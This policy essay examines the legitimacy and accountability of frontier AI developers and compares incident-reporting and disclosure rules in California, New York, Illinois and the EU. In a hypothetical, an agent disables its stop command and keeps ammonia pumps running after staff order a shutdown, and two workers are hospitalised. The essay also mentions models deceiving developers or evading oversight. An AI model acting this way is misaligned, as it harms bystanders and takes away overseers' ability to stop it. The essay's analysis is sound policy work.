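# Disclosure, public participation and competition as sources of democratic legitimacy for frontier AI

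## Legitimacy and accountability: what the terms mean for AI developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and are known as developers. A developer decides which requests its model will refuse, how the model handles contested questions of politics or medicine, when to release it, and how much risk of accident or misuse is acceptable. The public does not elect the executives who make these decisions, but the decisions also affect people who never use the models, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer screens with one.

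Three remedies often come up in debates about private power over AI. Developers could tell lawmakers and regulators what they are building, they could let the public shape the rules that models follow, or governments could rely on competition so that rivals keep each developer in check. Supporters present all three as ways to make that power more democratic, but "democratic" and "legitimate" cover several different things here, and a measure that achieves one may do nothing for another.

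In an October 2026 interview, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and the freedom to use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Altman would not give up those benefits for a guarantee against hacking, fraud and other misuse, but he did not extend this to the gravest dangers, such as people losing control of AI systems. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice. Anyone may hold Altman's opinion, and an elected minister might share it. The objection has force because Altman runs a company that can act on the opinion, and some of the harm will fall on people who disagree. Evidence about whether AI does more good than harm cannot settle whether OpenAI has the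 right to accept the harm on everyone's behalf.

### The right to decide and the public's belief in it

Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses. Normative legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or shape other people. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. Surveys and observation can measure perceived legitimacy, but judging normative legitimacy involves moral and political argument.

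The sociologist Max Weber argued that the legitimacy of modern states rests on a widespread belief that officials hold their posts under rules and act within them. The political theorist David Beetham objected in 1991 that belief alone is too weak a test, since a government could pass it through successful propaganda. Beetham set three criteria: power follows established rules, people can justify those rules by beliefs they share with the powerful, and there are visible acts of consent. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), is the most direct recent treatment of the subject for AI. It draws on both writers and uses "legitimacy" in the perceived sense throughout. Its claims are therefore about what publics will recognise as rightful, even when other authors cite them as claims about what is rightful.

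Research on Chinese public opinion shows that perceived legitimacy can differ from the right to govern. Abiri cites Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that legal form alone, without guarantees of rights or independent courts, made respondents in China see policies as more legitimate, even the censorship of online speech. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard and a neutral official, had a larger effect. On most democratic theories, the respondents' better opinion gave the censors no right to censor. Conversely, a government that wins a properly run election has a right to govern even if most of the losing side believes the count was rigged.

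AI developers can easily copy the outward forms of law. A company can publish a rulebook, number its versions, appoint a review board and explain its decisions in the style of a court. Abiri thinks these forms can do real good by making a company's conduct more predictable and easier to criticise, but also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which the documents and boards multiply while practice stays the same. If public trust rises after a developer adopts these forms, the rise could reflect either those benefits or legitimacy-washing.

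### Why a safe and useful model may still lack legitimacy

Engineers use the word alignment for the work of making an AI system pursue the right objectives and behave safely. Abiri distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether the system meets its objectives without causing harm, from legitimacy, which concerns what right someone has to set those objectives and whether the people who live with the system accept that authority. Suppose a developer trains a model to discuss euthanasia in a balanced way, and every test finds that it does. The tests confirm that the model matches the developer's idea of balance, but they don't establish why that idea should be the one that hundreds of millions of users encounter.

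Abiri's main evidence is social media. The large platforms gave people wider access to an audience, made organising easier and offered new ways to create, yet they still faced a crisis of authority as people asked why a handful of firms should rule online speech. The case is suggestive but not conclusive, because critics also complained about results, above all the spread of false and radicalising material. Some of the anger may therefore have come from poor performance rather than a lack of legitimate authority.

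The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a sharper example in *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024). During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies hoped to use smartphone apps to trace people's contacts. An app that fed a central database would have helped human contact tracers most, but it would have reduced privacy. Apps could work properly on iPhones and Android phones only through a Bluetooth protocol built by Apple and Google, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that could not support the manual tracers. Lazar argues that even if the companies weighed privacy against public health correctly, they made a choice for everyone that belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

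Legitimacy does not guarantee safety either. A representative public body could approve a model's rules, and the model could still turn out to be dangerous. Abiri says that law cannot substitute for safety, and treats legitimacy as a second aim alongside alignment.

### Who had a say, was the procedure fair, and did the result serve people?

Scholars of the European Union faced a similar problem earlier, because the Union makes binding rules at some distance from voters. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the decision solves their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from how openly, fairly and competently the decision is made. Lazar arrives at a similar division from moral philosophy, with three standards for anyone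 who exercises power.

| Question | Scharpf and Schmidt | Lazar | Applied to the release of a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had a say? | Input | Proper authority ("who") | Did the people whom the model will affect, or their representatives, take part in the decision? |
| Was the procedure fair and open? | Throughput | Procedural legitimacy ("how") | Did the developer follow known criteria, give reasons and let outsiders challenge the result? |
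| Did the result serve people? | Output | Substantive justification ("what") | Did the benefits outweigh the harms, and who bore the harms? |

The two schemes do not match exactly. A developer that consults thousands of people before a release has improved its input, even if it keeps the final decision, but proper authority requires more. Lazar argues that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more the authority to run it should come from those people, and a consultation that the company may ignore transfers no authority. On procedure, Lazar borrows from the rule of law. Like cases should be treated alike, people should be able to understand why a decision went against them and contest it, and those who persistently misuse their power should be reviewed and, if necessary, removed. The ability of affected people to have a decision reviewed and changed is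 usually called contestability.

Schmidt also argued that good results and a strong public say can each partly make up for weakness in the other, but good procedure can't make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure can undermine both. If that is right, a developer that publishes its safety tests and explains its release decisions protects itself against complaints about procedure but doesn't answer Austin's complaint about Altman. Schmidt was writing about public institutions, and the pattern may be weaker for companies because customers may care more about results than citizens do.

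### What it takes to hold a developer accountable

Accountability is a narrower idea than legitimacy, though people often use the word for good conduct in general. The standard definition, from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The process has three steps: information, debate and judgement.

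A hypothetical incident shows what each step adds. A hospital group uses a developer's model to sort patients' messages by urgency. After an update, the model starts marking some Spanish messages about chest pain as routine, and three patients wait days for a reply.

In the first step, the developer has to tell a forum, such as a health regulator, what the update changed, which tests it ran beforehand and why those tests missed the fault. A public apology in a blog post would not be enough, because Bovens requires the actor to describe and justify its conduct to a specific forum to which it owes an account. In the second step, the regulator's staff question the account. They ask for the test results, learn that the developer tested the update only on English messages, and ask who approved the release on that basis. In the third step, the regulator judges whether the testing was adequate.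 It might fine the developer, order it to withdraw the update, or take no action if it finds the testing reasonable.

That last possibility still counts as accountability. For Bovens, the actor must face possible consequences, but none have to follow in a given case. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only publish findings may prompt a parliament to act, and bad publicity can itself be a consequence. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption. She went before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, and the publicity also wrecked her public image.

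The definition also excludes transparency and participation, which are often treated as forms of accountability. Transparency is a precondition, since a forum needs information, but there is no accountability unless a forum examines that information. If the developer in the example had published its test results and no regulator had the power to ask about them, the process would have stopped after the first step. Participation is excluded because accountability concerns past conduct, and a panel of patients who advised on the update before its release would have contributed to the decision itself. Bovens accepts that participation may contribute greatly to legitimacy, and asks only that people study it separately from accountability.

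### Authorisation and constraint

Even perfect accountability doesn't settle whether an actor has the right to hold power, because it begins with an actor who already holds it. Authorisation is an act or procedure by which the people affected, or their representatives, give someone the right to decide. A constraint limits how someone uses power, but does not by itself give anyone the right to hold it.

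Until 1997 the British government appointed the governor of colonial Hong Kong, and residents had no vote on the appointment. Still, a director of audit examined public spending, courts could overturn unlawful decisions, and from 1974 an anti-corruption commission investigated officials. Residents gained a good deal from these checks, but passing every audit would not have given a governor a mandate from them. The opposite case is a newly elected mayor in a town with no auditor and weak courts, who has the residents' authorisation but hardly any constraints.

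Authorisation does not require an election. Nobody votes for the head of a central bank, but a legislature typically passes the statute that sets the bank's task, and a later legislature can amend it. Judges are not elected in most countries either, so the complaint that nobody elected Altman is incomplete. The fuller complaint is that no representative body gave OpenAI the task of deciding how much harm the world should accept, or kept the power to take that task back. Company law lets a firm trade, but it does not obviously authorise the firm to decide on other people's behalf what risks they should bear.

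Private bodies that imitate public ones fall on the constraint side of this line. Meta, Facebook's owner, set up an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about users' posts and issues reasoned opinions, rather like a court. Abiri grants that the board can reduce arbitrary decisions. The board helps justify how Meta moderates speech, but not why Meta should hold that power at all. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* raises the related concern that such corporate instruments may replace democratic regulation.

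The same argument has now arisen over Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave and is used to train them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the document is serious work and that Anthropic has been open about it, but denies that either fact amounts to democratic authorisation. Publication helps outsiders hold the company to account, because they can criticise the text and notice when a model departs from it. But Anthropic remains the author and can revise the text when it likes.

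### Does private power over AI need public justification?

The argument so far has assumed that developers owe the public this kind of justification. Lazar gives the fullest case that they do. That case starts with power, which one party has over another when it can substantially affect the other's prospects, options or beliefs and the other cannot do the same in return. Lazar calls automated systems "automatic authorities" when some people exercise such power through them, by largely determining what others may know, what they may have and what options they will face. Examples include search engines, credit-scoring systems and chatbots.

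The amount of power at stake depends on how deeply it affects a person, how much of the person's life it covers, and how many people one decision-maker can reach. Automation tends to increase all three. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Before such software existed, people could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. The head of the company that made COMPAS could do so by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

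According to this argument, power of this sort is suspect even when its holder means well. It threatens individual freedom because it lets some people interfere with the choices of others. It creates a hierarchy between people who should be equals. It also takes decisions about the shared terms of social life away from the people who share them. Lazar thinks good results may outweigh these objections, but only proper procedures and authority can remove them. The objections are compatible with using the technology. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Abiri that builds on Lazar, calls the shift towards automated governance inevitable and possibly desirable, and asks for legitimacy for that reason.

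Applying the idea of legitimacy to AI developers depends most on the claim that some of them govern. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines governing as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions. A chatbot that refuses a request applies its developer's norm to the user immediately, usually without appeal. Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately. If the system is secret or beyond their understanding, they cannot tell, so the powerful owe them explanations. On this view, developers who govern owe disclosure to the community as a whole, in addition to any duty to individual customers.

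One argument for letting AI companies decide what their models may say is that selling a product does not require a mandate from voters. An oven maker decides how hot the door may get, and a newspaper decides what to print. Neither has to be elected, because buyers choose the product, can stop using it, and can sue if it injures them. Public control over what a model may say might even be worse than private control, since it would give governments influence over a widely used source of information. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) took the companies' side after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledged that "no one" had elected him.

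Customers' consent justifies less than it seems to. The patients in the hypothetical incident never agreed to the developer's terms, and someone who disliked Apple and Google's design for contact tracing had few other phones to buy. But the reply can accept this point. Cars kill pedestrians who never consented to the risk, and governments respond with crash tests, speed limits and liability, without asking whether carmakers have a right to rule. Harm to third parties is therefore a good argument for regulation, but Lazar's further conclusion requires showing that a developer's rules are more like laws than like an oven's specifications.

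Amodei's statements fall on both sides of this divide. In a November 2026 essay, reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely. That is an argument for constraint, and a carmaker could accept it. Days earlier, Amodei had gone further. In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that a society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for greater efficiency or security. Amodei was rejecting the idea that AI systems should govern people. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely applied the principle to the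 companies, objecting that no one voted for the attempt to build machines that replace human beings.

The answer may depend on the decision. A user who dislikes one model's refusals can try a rival model, so in that case the comparison with ordinary products is strong. The comparison is weaker when a developer accepts a risk on everyone's behalf, because nobody can escape that risk by switching suppliers. People who live beside a chemical plant are in a similar position. No one expects the plant's director to stand for election, but in many countries the plant cannot open without a permit, which a public authority can refuse.

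## What developers must disclose to lawmakers and regulators

The three American states with frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, do not require a permit of that kind. A developer can release a model there without approval if it publishes how it handles severe risks and reports serious incidents to a state agency. European Union officials can demand more information, while the US federal government asks developers to provide it voluntarily. These laws mostly secure information, which is the first step of accountability in Bovens's terms. They differ in who receives the information and whether the recipient can ask follow-up questions.

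California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) in September 2025, and its main duties took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework. New York and Illinois then borrowed much of its wording. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 passed the state senate 52–5 and the house 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers operate the same models in those states as elsewhere.

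### Who the laws cover and what they must publish

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and the heavier duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, but the clauses that set fines for failing to report cover only large developers.

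The laws concern "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by a model: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover how a model discusses euthanasia or which job applicants' letters it ranks higher. The laws therefore require little or no explanation of most of the choices that make developers look like governors.

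A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. None of the three legislatures set the thresholds. The developer decides how much risk is tolerable, but violates the law if it breaks its own framework. It can lawfully weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

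Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model, covering basic facts such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires those summaries in a machine-readable format.

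A developer may redact any of these published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The statement covers company names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Neither legislature gave officials the power to reject it because a model is dangerous, so this registration requirement does not work as a safety permit.

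The EU's 2024 AI Act covers more companies. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market. Every provider must keep technical documentation ready for the European Commission's AI Office, give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, have further duties. They must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

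The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can show compliance by following the Code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model, with little or no redaction, and publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, by contrast, the published document is the main one, and the state does not routinely receive a fuller version.

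### One incident under four sets of rules

None of the three state laws would require a report of the hospital incident in the previous section, in which an updated model marked messages about chest pain as routine. The states recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident": someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, resulting in death or injury; a catastrophic risk materialises; a developer loses control of a model, which then kills or injures someone; or a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that does its job badly fits none of these, even if patients become seriously ill. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, so a developer might have to report the same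 fault there.

Suppose instead that an agent, a model set up to act by itself over many steps, runs the refrigeration in an Ohio food warehouse. On Monday 1 March 2027 the staff order it to shut down. The agent disables the stop command and keeps the pumps running, and leaking ammonia puts two workers in hospital. At noon on Wednesday 3 March, engineers at the large developer that made the model read the logs and see what happened. On Monday 8 March the developer's internal review panel formally concludes that the developer lost control of the model.

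The location of the injury hardly matters, because none of the three states limits reports to injuries within its borders. New York's law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York. If the same agent is still running other warehouses and could kill someone at any moment, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police or a fire service.

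Otherwise the deadlines differ. California gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but the statute does not define that word. The report is due on 18 March if the period starts when the engineers read the logs, or on 23 March if it starts when the panel reaches its conclusion. New York allows 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Under the second trigger, the report is due by noon on Saturday 6 March. A developer might argue that the "or" lets it wait for its panel, but then the second trigger would have very little effect. Illinois avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

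The states also differ in who receives the reports. California's go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which takes them through the channel described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to both the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. A report can be very short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. No state's statute requires the logs, the cause or a plan to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more may amend its report, but does not have to.

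If the warehouse were in Rotterdam, the AI Act would require a report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under the Code of Practice, the developer has two days from learning of its model's involvement to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. The deadline for reporting the two workers' injuries would therefore be later than in New York. But the Code also calls for an analysis of the cause, updates at least every four weeks while the problem lasts, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

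American legislators may not hear about an incident for some time. California's agency or attorney general may forward an incident report to the legislature, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but neither has to. The agency must send an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The March incident would normally appear in the second, ten months after the leak. New York's first annual report is due at the start of 2028. Illinois's is due by January 2029, almost two years after the workers went to hospital.

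The public has even less access, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. A journalist who requested the warehouse report would have no right to it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
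| Incident report due | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm (Code) |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
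| First annual summary for legislators | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | No equivalent duty |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. One million dollars is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer counts as large, and a much smaller share of the leading companies' revenue.

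### Models that never leave the company

A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. Inside the company, it may write software, run experiments and have access to the systems meant to restrain it. A law that applied only from public release would miss these internal uses, so the three states have tried to cover them. Large developers must send the state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule and notifies the agency, but in New York the agency must agree to it.

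The duty covers summaries of assessments, so the developer decides how thorough each assessment is. The developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and must follow that framework. But an official who receives a two-page summary of a long technical study cannot tell from the summary what the developer left out.

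Very few people will read these internal-use summaries. California and Illinois restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and all three states exempt them from public-records requests. New York allows its office to pass them to other government bodies. California's corresponding clause lists incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries. The mandatory annual report covers only incidents. A California legislator could therefore receive everything the act requires the agency to send and learn nothing from it about the most capable model in the state.

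The EU's rules have a different gap because they apply to models that a company places on the market. A recital to the AI Act excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that follows the Code must consider risks while developing a model it means to sell, but the rules may not cover a model it intends to use only internally.

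### Protection for employees who report

When only employees can see a model, the state depends on them to learn whether the company describes it truthfully. California forbids frontier developers from punishing or contractually silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Each quarter, they must share the reports with directors and officers, but must not share a report with any director or officer accused in it.

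If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. That is a demanding standard in civil cases. The court may also award the employee's legal fees.

The whistleblower protection is stronger because developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Before SB 53, an engineer who saw the company skip a test promised in its framework may have had no legal violation to report. Now failure to follow the framework is a violation, and the engineer can report it without showing that disaster was likely. The main limit is that the protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears something alarming has to rely on California's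 general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations and testimony to public bodies holding an inquiry.

Illinois copies most of these rules, including the internal channel. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on other laws. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act.

### What each audience can do with the information

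In Illinois, an outside auditor will see the most. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company published, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this as a move from transparency to independent verification. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version of California's bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before enactment.

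The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, and how well its internal controls work. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is any good, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. The auditor can recommend changes but cannot order them. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access, might see more than an auditor who visits once a year. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends the same copy to the state. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still apply the same redactions, so the private auditor may know more than the officials who enforce the law.

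Executive agencies can act on what they learn, but their powers vary. California's emergency office must review incident reports, and the attorney general can sue for fines. The state's act doesn't expressly let either of them demand a developer's internal records, although the attorney general may have investigative powers under other laws. New York's office has broader powers. It can write rules and consider requiring more information after an incident, and each large developer must name a contact person to receive its inquiries. The EU's AI Office can require documents, test a model itself and, if the risk is serious enough, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers are the closest of the three to a permit system, but the office uses them after the model is on the market.

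Legislators can do things that no agency can, such as changing the thresholds, holding a public hearing or requiring permits for some models. They could also give a developer's decisions some of the authorisation that the companies now lack. Yet the state laws guarantee them only the anonymised summary. New York sends its report to the leaders of both parties in each chamber and to the senior members of two committees, so the governing party cannot keep it to itself. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation, but legislators will find it hard to learn from evidence that does not show which company failed or how.

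Members of the public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, compare them with a company's conduct, and switch suppliers or complain to an elected representative. They can also report incidents, although the agencies are only required to review reports from developers. Members of the public cannot enforce the laws. The New York and Illinois acts create no private right to sue over a violation, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines.

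### How much secrecy is justified?

The best argument for confidentiality is security. A full account of how an agent disabled its stop command could help someone reproduce the trick before other companies have fixed the flaw, and a report on stolen weights might reveal how the thief got in. The California Legislature justified the exemption this way, finding that publication of the reports "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Confidentiality may also produce more candid reports. A company that expects every admission to become public will have its lawyers write as little as the law allows, and may define "discovery" so that it happens as late as possible.

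Developers can reasonably withhold the details of training and safeguards as trade secrets, because rivals could copy them. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding incident reports, since a date and a short, plain statement seldom contain anything a competitor could use.

The main objection to the exemptions is that they cover whole reports. For published frameworks, the same legislatures chose a narrower approach, in which the developer redacts particular passages and says why. They could have treated incident reports the same way, or delayed publication until the developer had fixed the fault. Instead, a report stays exempt from public-records laws even long after its risks have passed. The developer also decides first what to redact from its published documents, and none of the three statutes sets up a routine check on those decisions. Lazar's publicity requirement, that people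 must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately, is hard to meet when the public cannot read the most revealing documents.

American aviation shows that partial disclosure can work. Since the 1970s NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation staff, removed the names, and published many of the accounts in some detail in a searchable database. The model would work less well for AI, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of large AI developers, so a detailed account would often identify the company. But hiding a company's identity does much less to protect the public than hiding a method of attack. The security argument supports redaction and delay, but I see little in it to support permanent anonymity for the developer.

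### The federal position

The federal government has no comparable disclosure law, but it has begun to ask for early access to new models. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. It invites developers to give the government and "trusted partners" access before release, and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

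The government's access would begin up to 30 days before wider release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that an earlier version proposed 90 days. PBS reported that Trump had declined to sign an earlier text on 21 May, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Unlike the state laws, early access could let officials examine a model itself before the public can use it. But developers can decline to take part, and the order gives officials no power to block a release.

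In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require every large frontier developer to hire at least one independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says these assessors would judge whether a developer's framework achieves acceptable levels of risk mitigation. That goes beyond the Illinois audit, because a company could fail even if it followed its framework perfectly. The draft calls for audits twice a year and would protect the assessors from some liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This protection might attract more firms to the work, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

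The draft would also restrict state regulation of AI model development for three years, and it drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. State attorneys general would still help enforce the federal rules. Whether the public would gain from the exchange depends on the final text. Stronger outside assessment could benefit the public more than three similar state laws, but states would lose the power to experiment, and Illinois's audit requirement came from such experimentation.

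On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. It would set national rules for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. One of its aims, according to the sponsors' summary reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), is to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, which implies displacing at least some state rules. Introducing a bill doesn't change the law, so New York's act, including the registration requirement, is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

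Federal rules could replace parts of the state laws even without a ban. Each state allows a developer to meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as at least equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports, but California would not, so its agency could stop learning of incidents that developers now report to it directly. In Illinois, the federal standard must also match the state's audit requirement, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A defence agency could therefore require secrecy about a model in its contract, without a vote in Congress.

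## Whether disclosure leads to consequences

The disclosure laws give officials, auditors and the public some new information about frontier AI. A developer has little reason to behave differently unless someone who receives that information can understand it and penalize the company.

### When information changes conduct

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure rules on subjects from car safety to toxic emissions. They described success as a cycle. People receive information when they are about to make a choice, understand it, and choose differently because of it. The disclosing organisation notices the change and improves to win them back. One success they cited was Los Angeles County's 1998 requirement that restaurants display a letter grade for hygiene. Diners could read the grade quickly and eat elsewhere, so a poor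 grade could lose the owner money that same evening. Inspection scores rose, although later researchers disputed how much food poisoning the grades prevented.

Frontier AI doesn't fit this cycle well. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A customer who reads it and dislikes the safeguards can cancel a subscription but is still exposed to any catastrophe the models cause. Specialists therefore have to do most of the reading for the public, and the company can ignore them unless they have some power over it.

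In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox treated power as central to whether disclosure has consequences. Fox distinguished "soft" accountability, in which an institution has to answer for its conduct, from "hard" accountability, which adds sanctions or compensation. Publicity alone works through shame, so it has little effect on an institution that can tolerate embarrassment. Fox also distinguished clear disclosure, which shows how an institution behaves and who is responsible, from opaque disclosure, which releases data without showing either.

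Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford added in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people can look inside an algorithmic system and still not understand it. Even its engineers may be unable to explain a particular output, and a published description soon goes out of date if the system keeps changing. An organisation can also hide an important fact in a very large release. On these accounts, a longer safety report is better than a short one only if it reaches a reader who can act on it.

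### How much developers publish

Developers published less in 2025 than in 2024, at least by the most systematic measure available. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public about their data, their models and the use of those models. One indicator in an earlier edition was whether a company disclosed the wages it paid data labelers. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 six months later. It fell to 40 in the 2025 edition.

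The fall partly reflects a harder test, as the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter. They also added companies they had not scored before, including xAI and Midjourney, which came last with 14 points each. IBM scored 95, and the best-known frontier developers landed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain nothing by coming first, which is consistent with the work of Fung, Graham and Weil.

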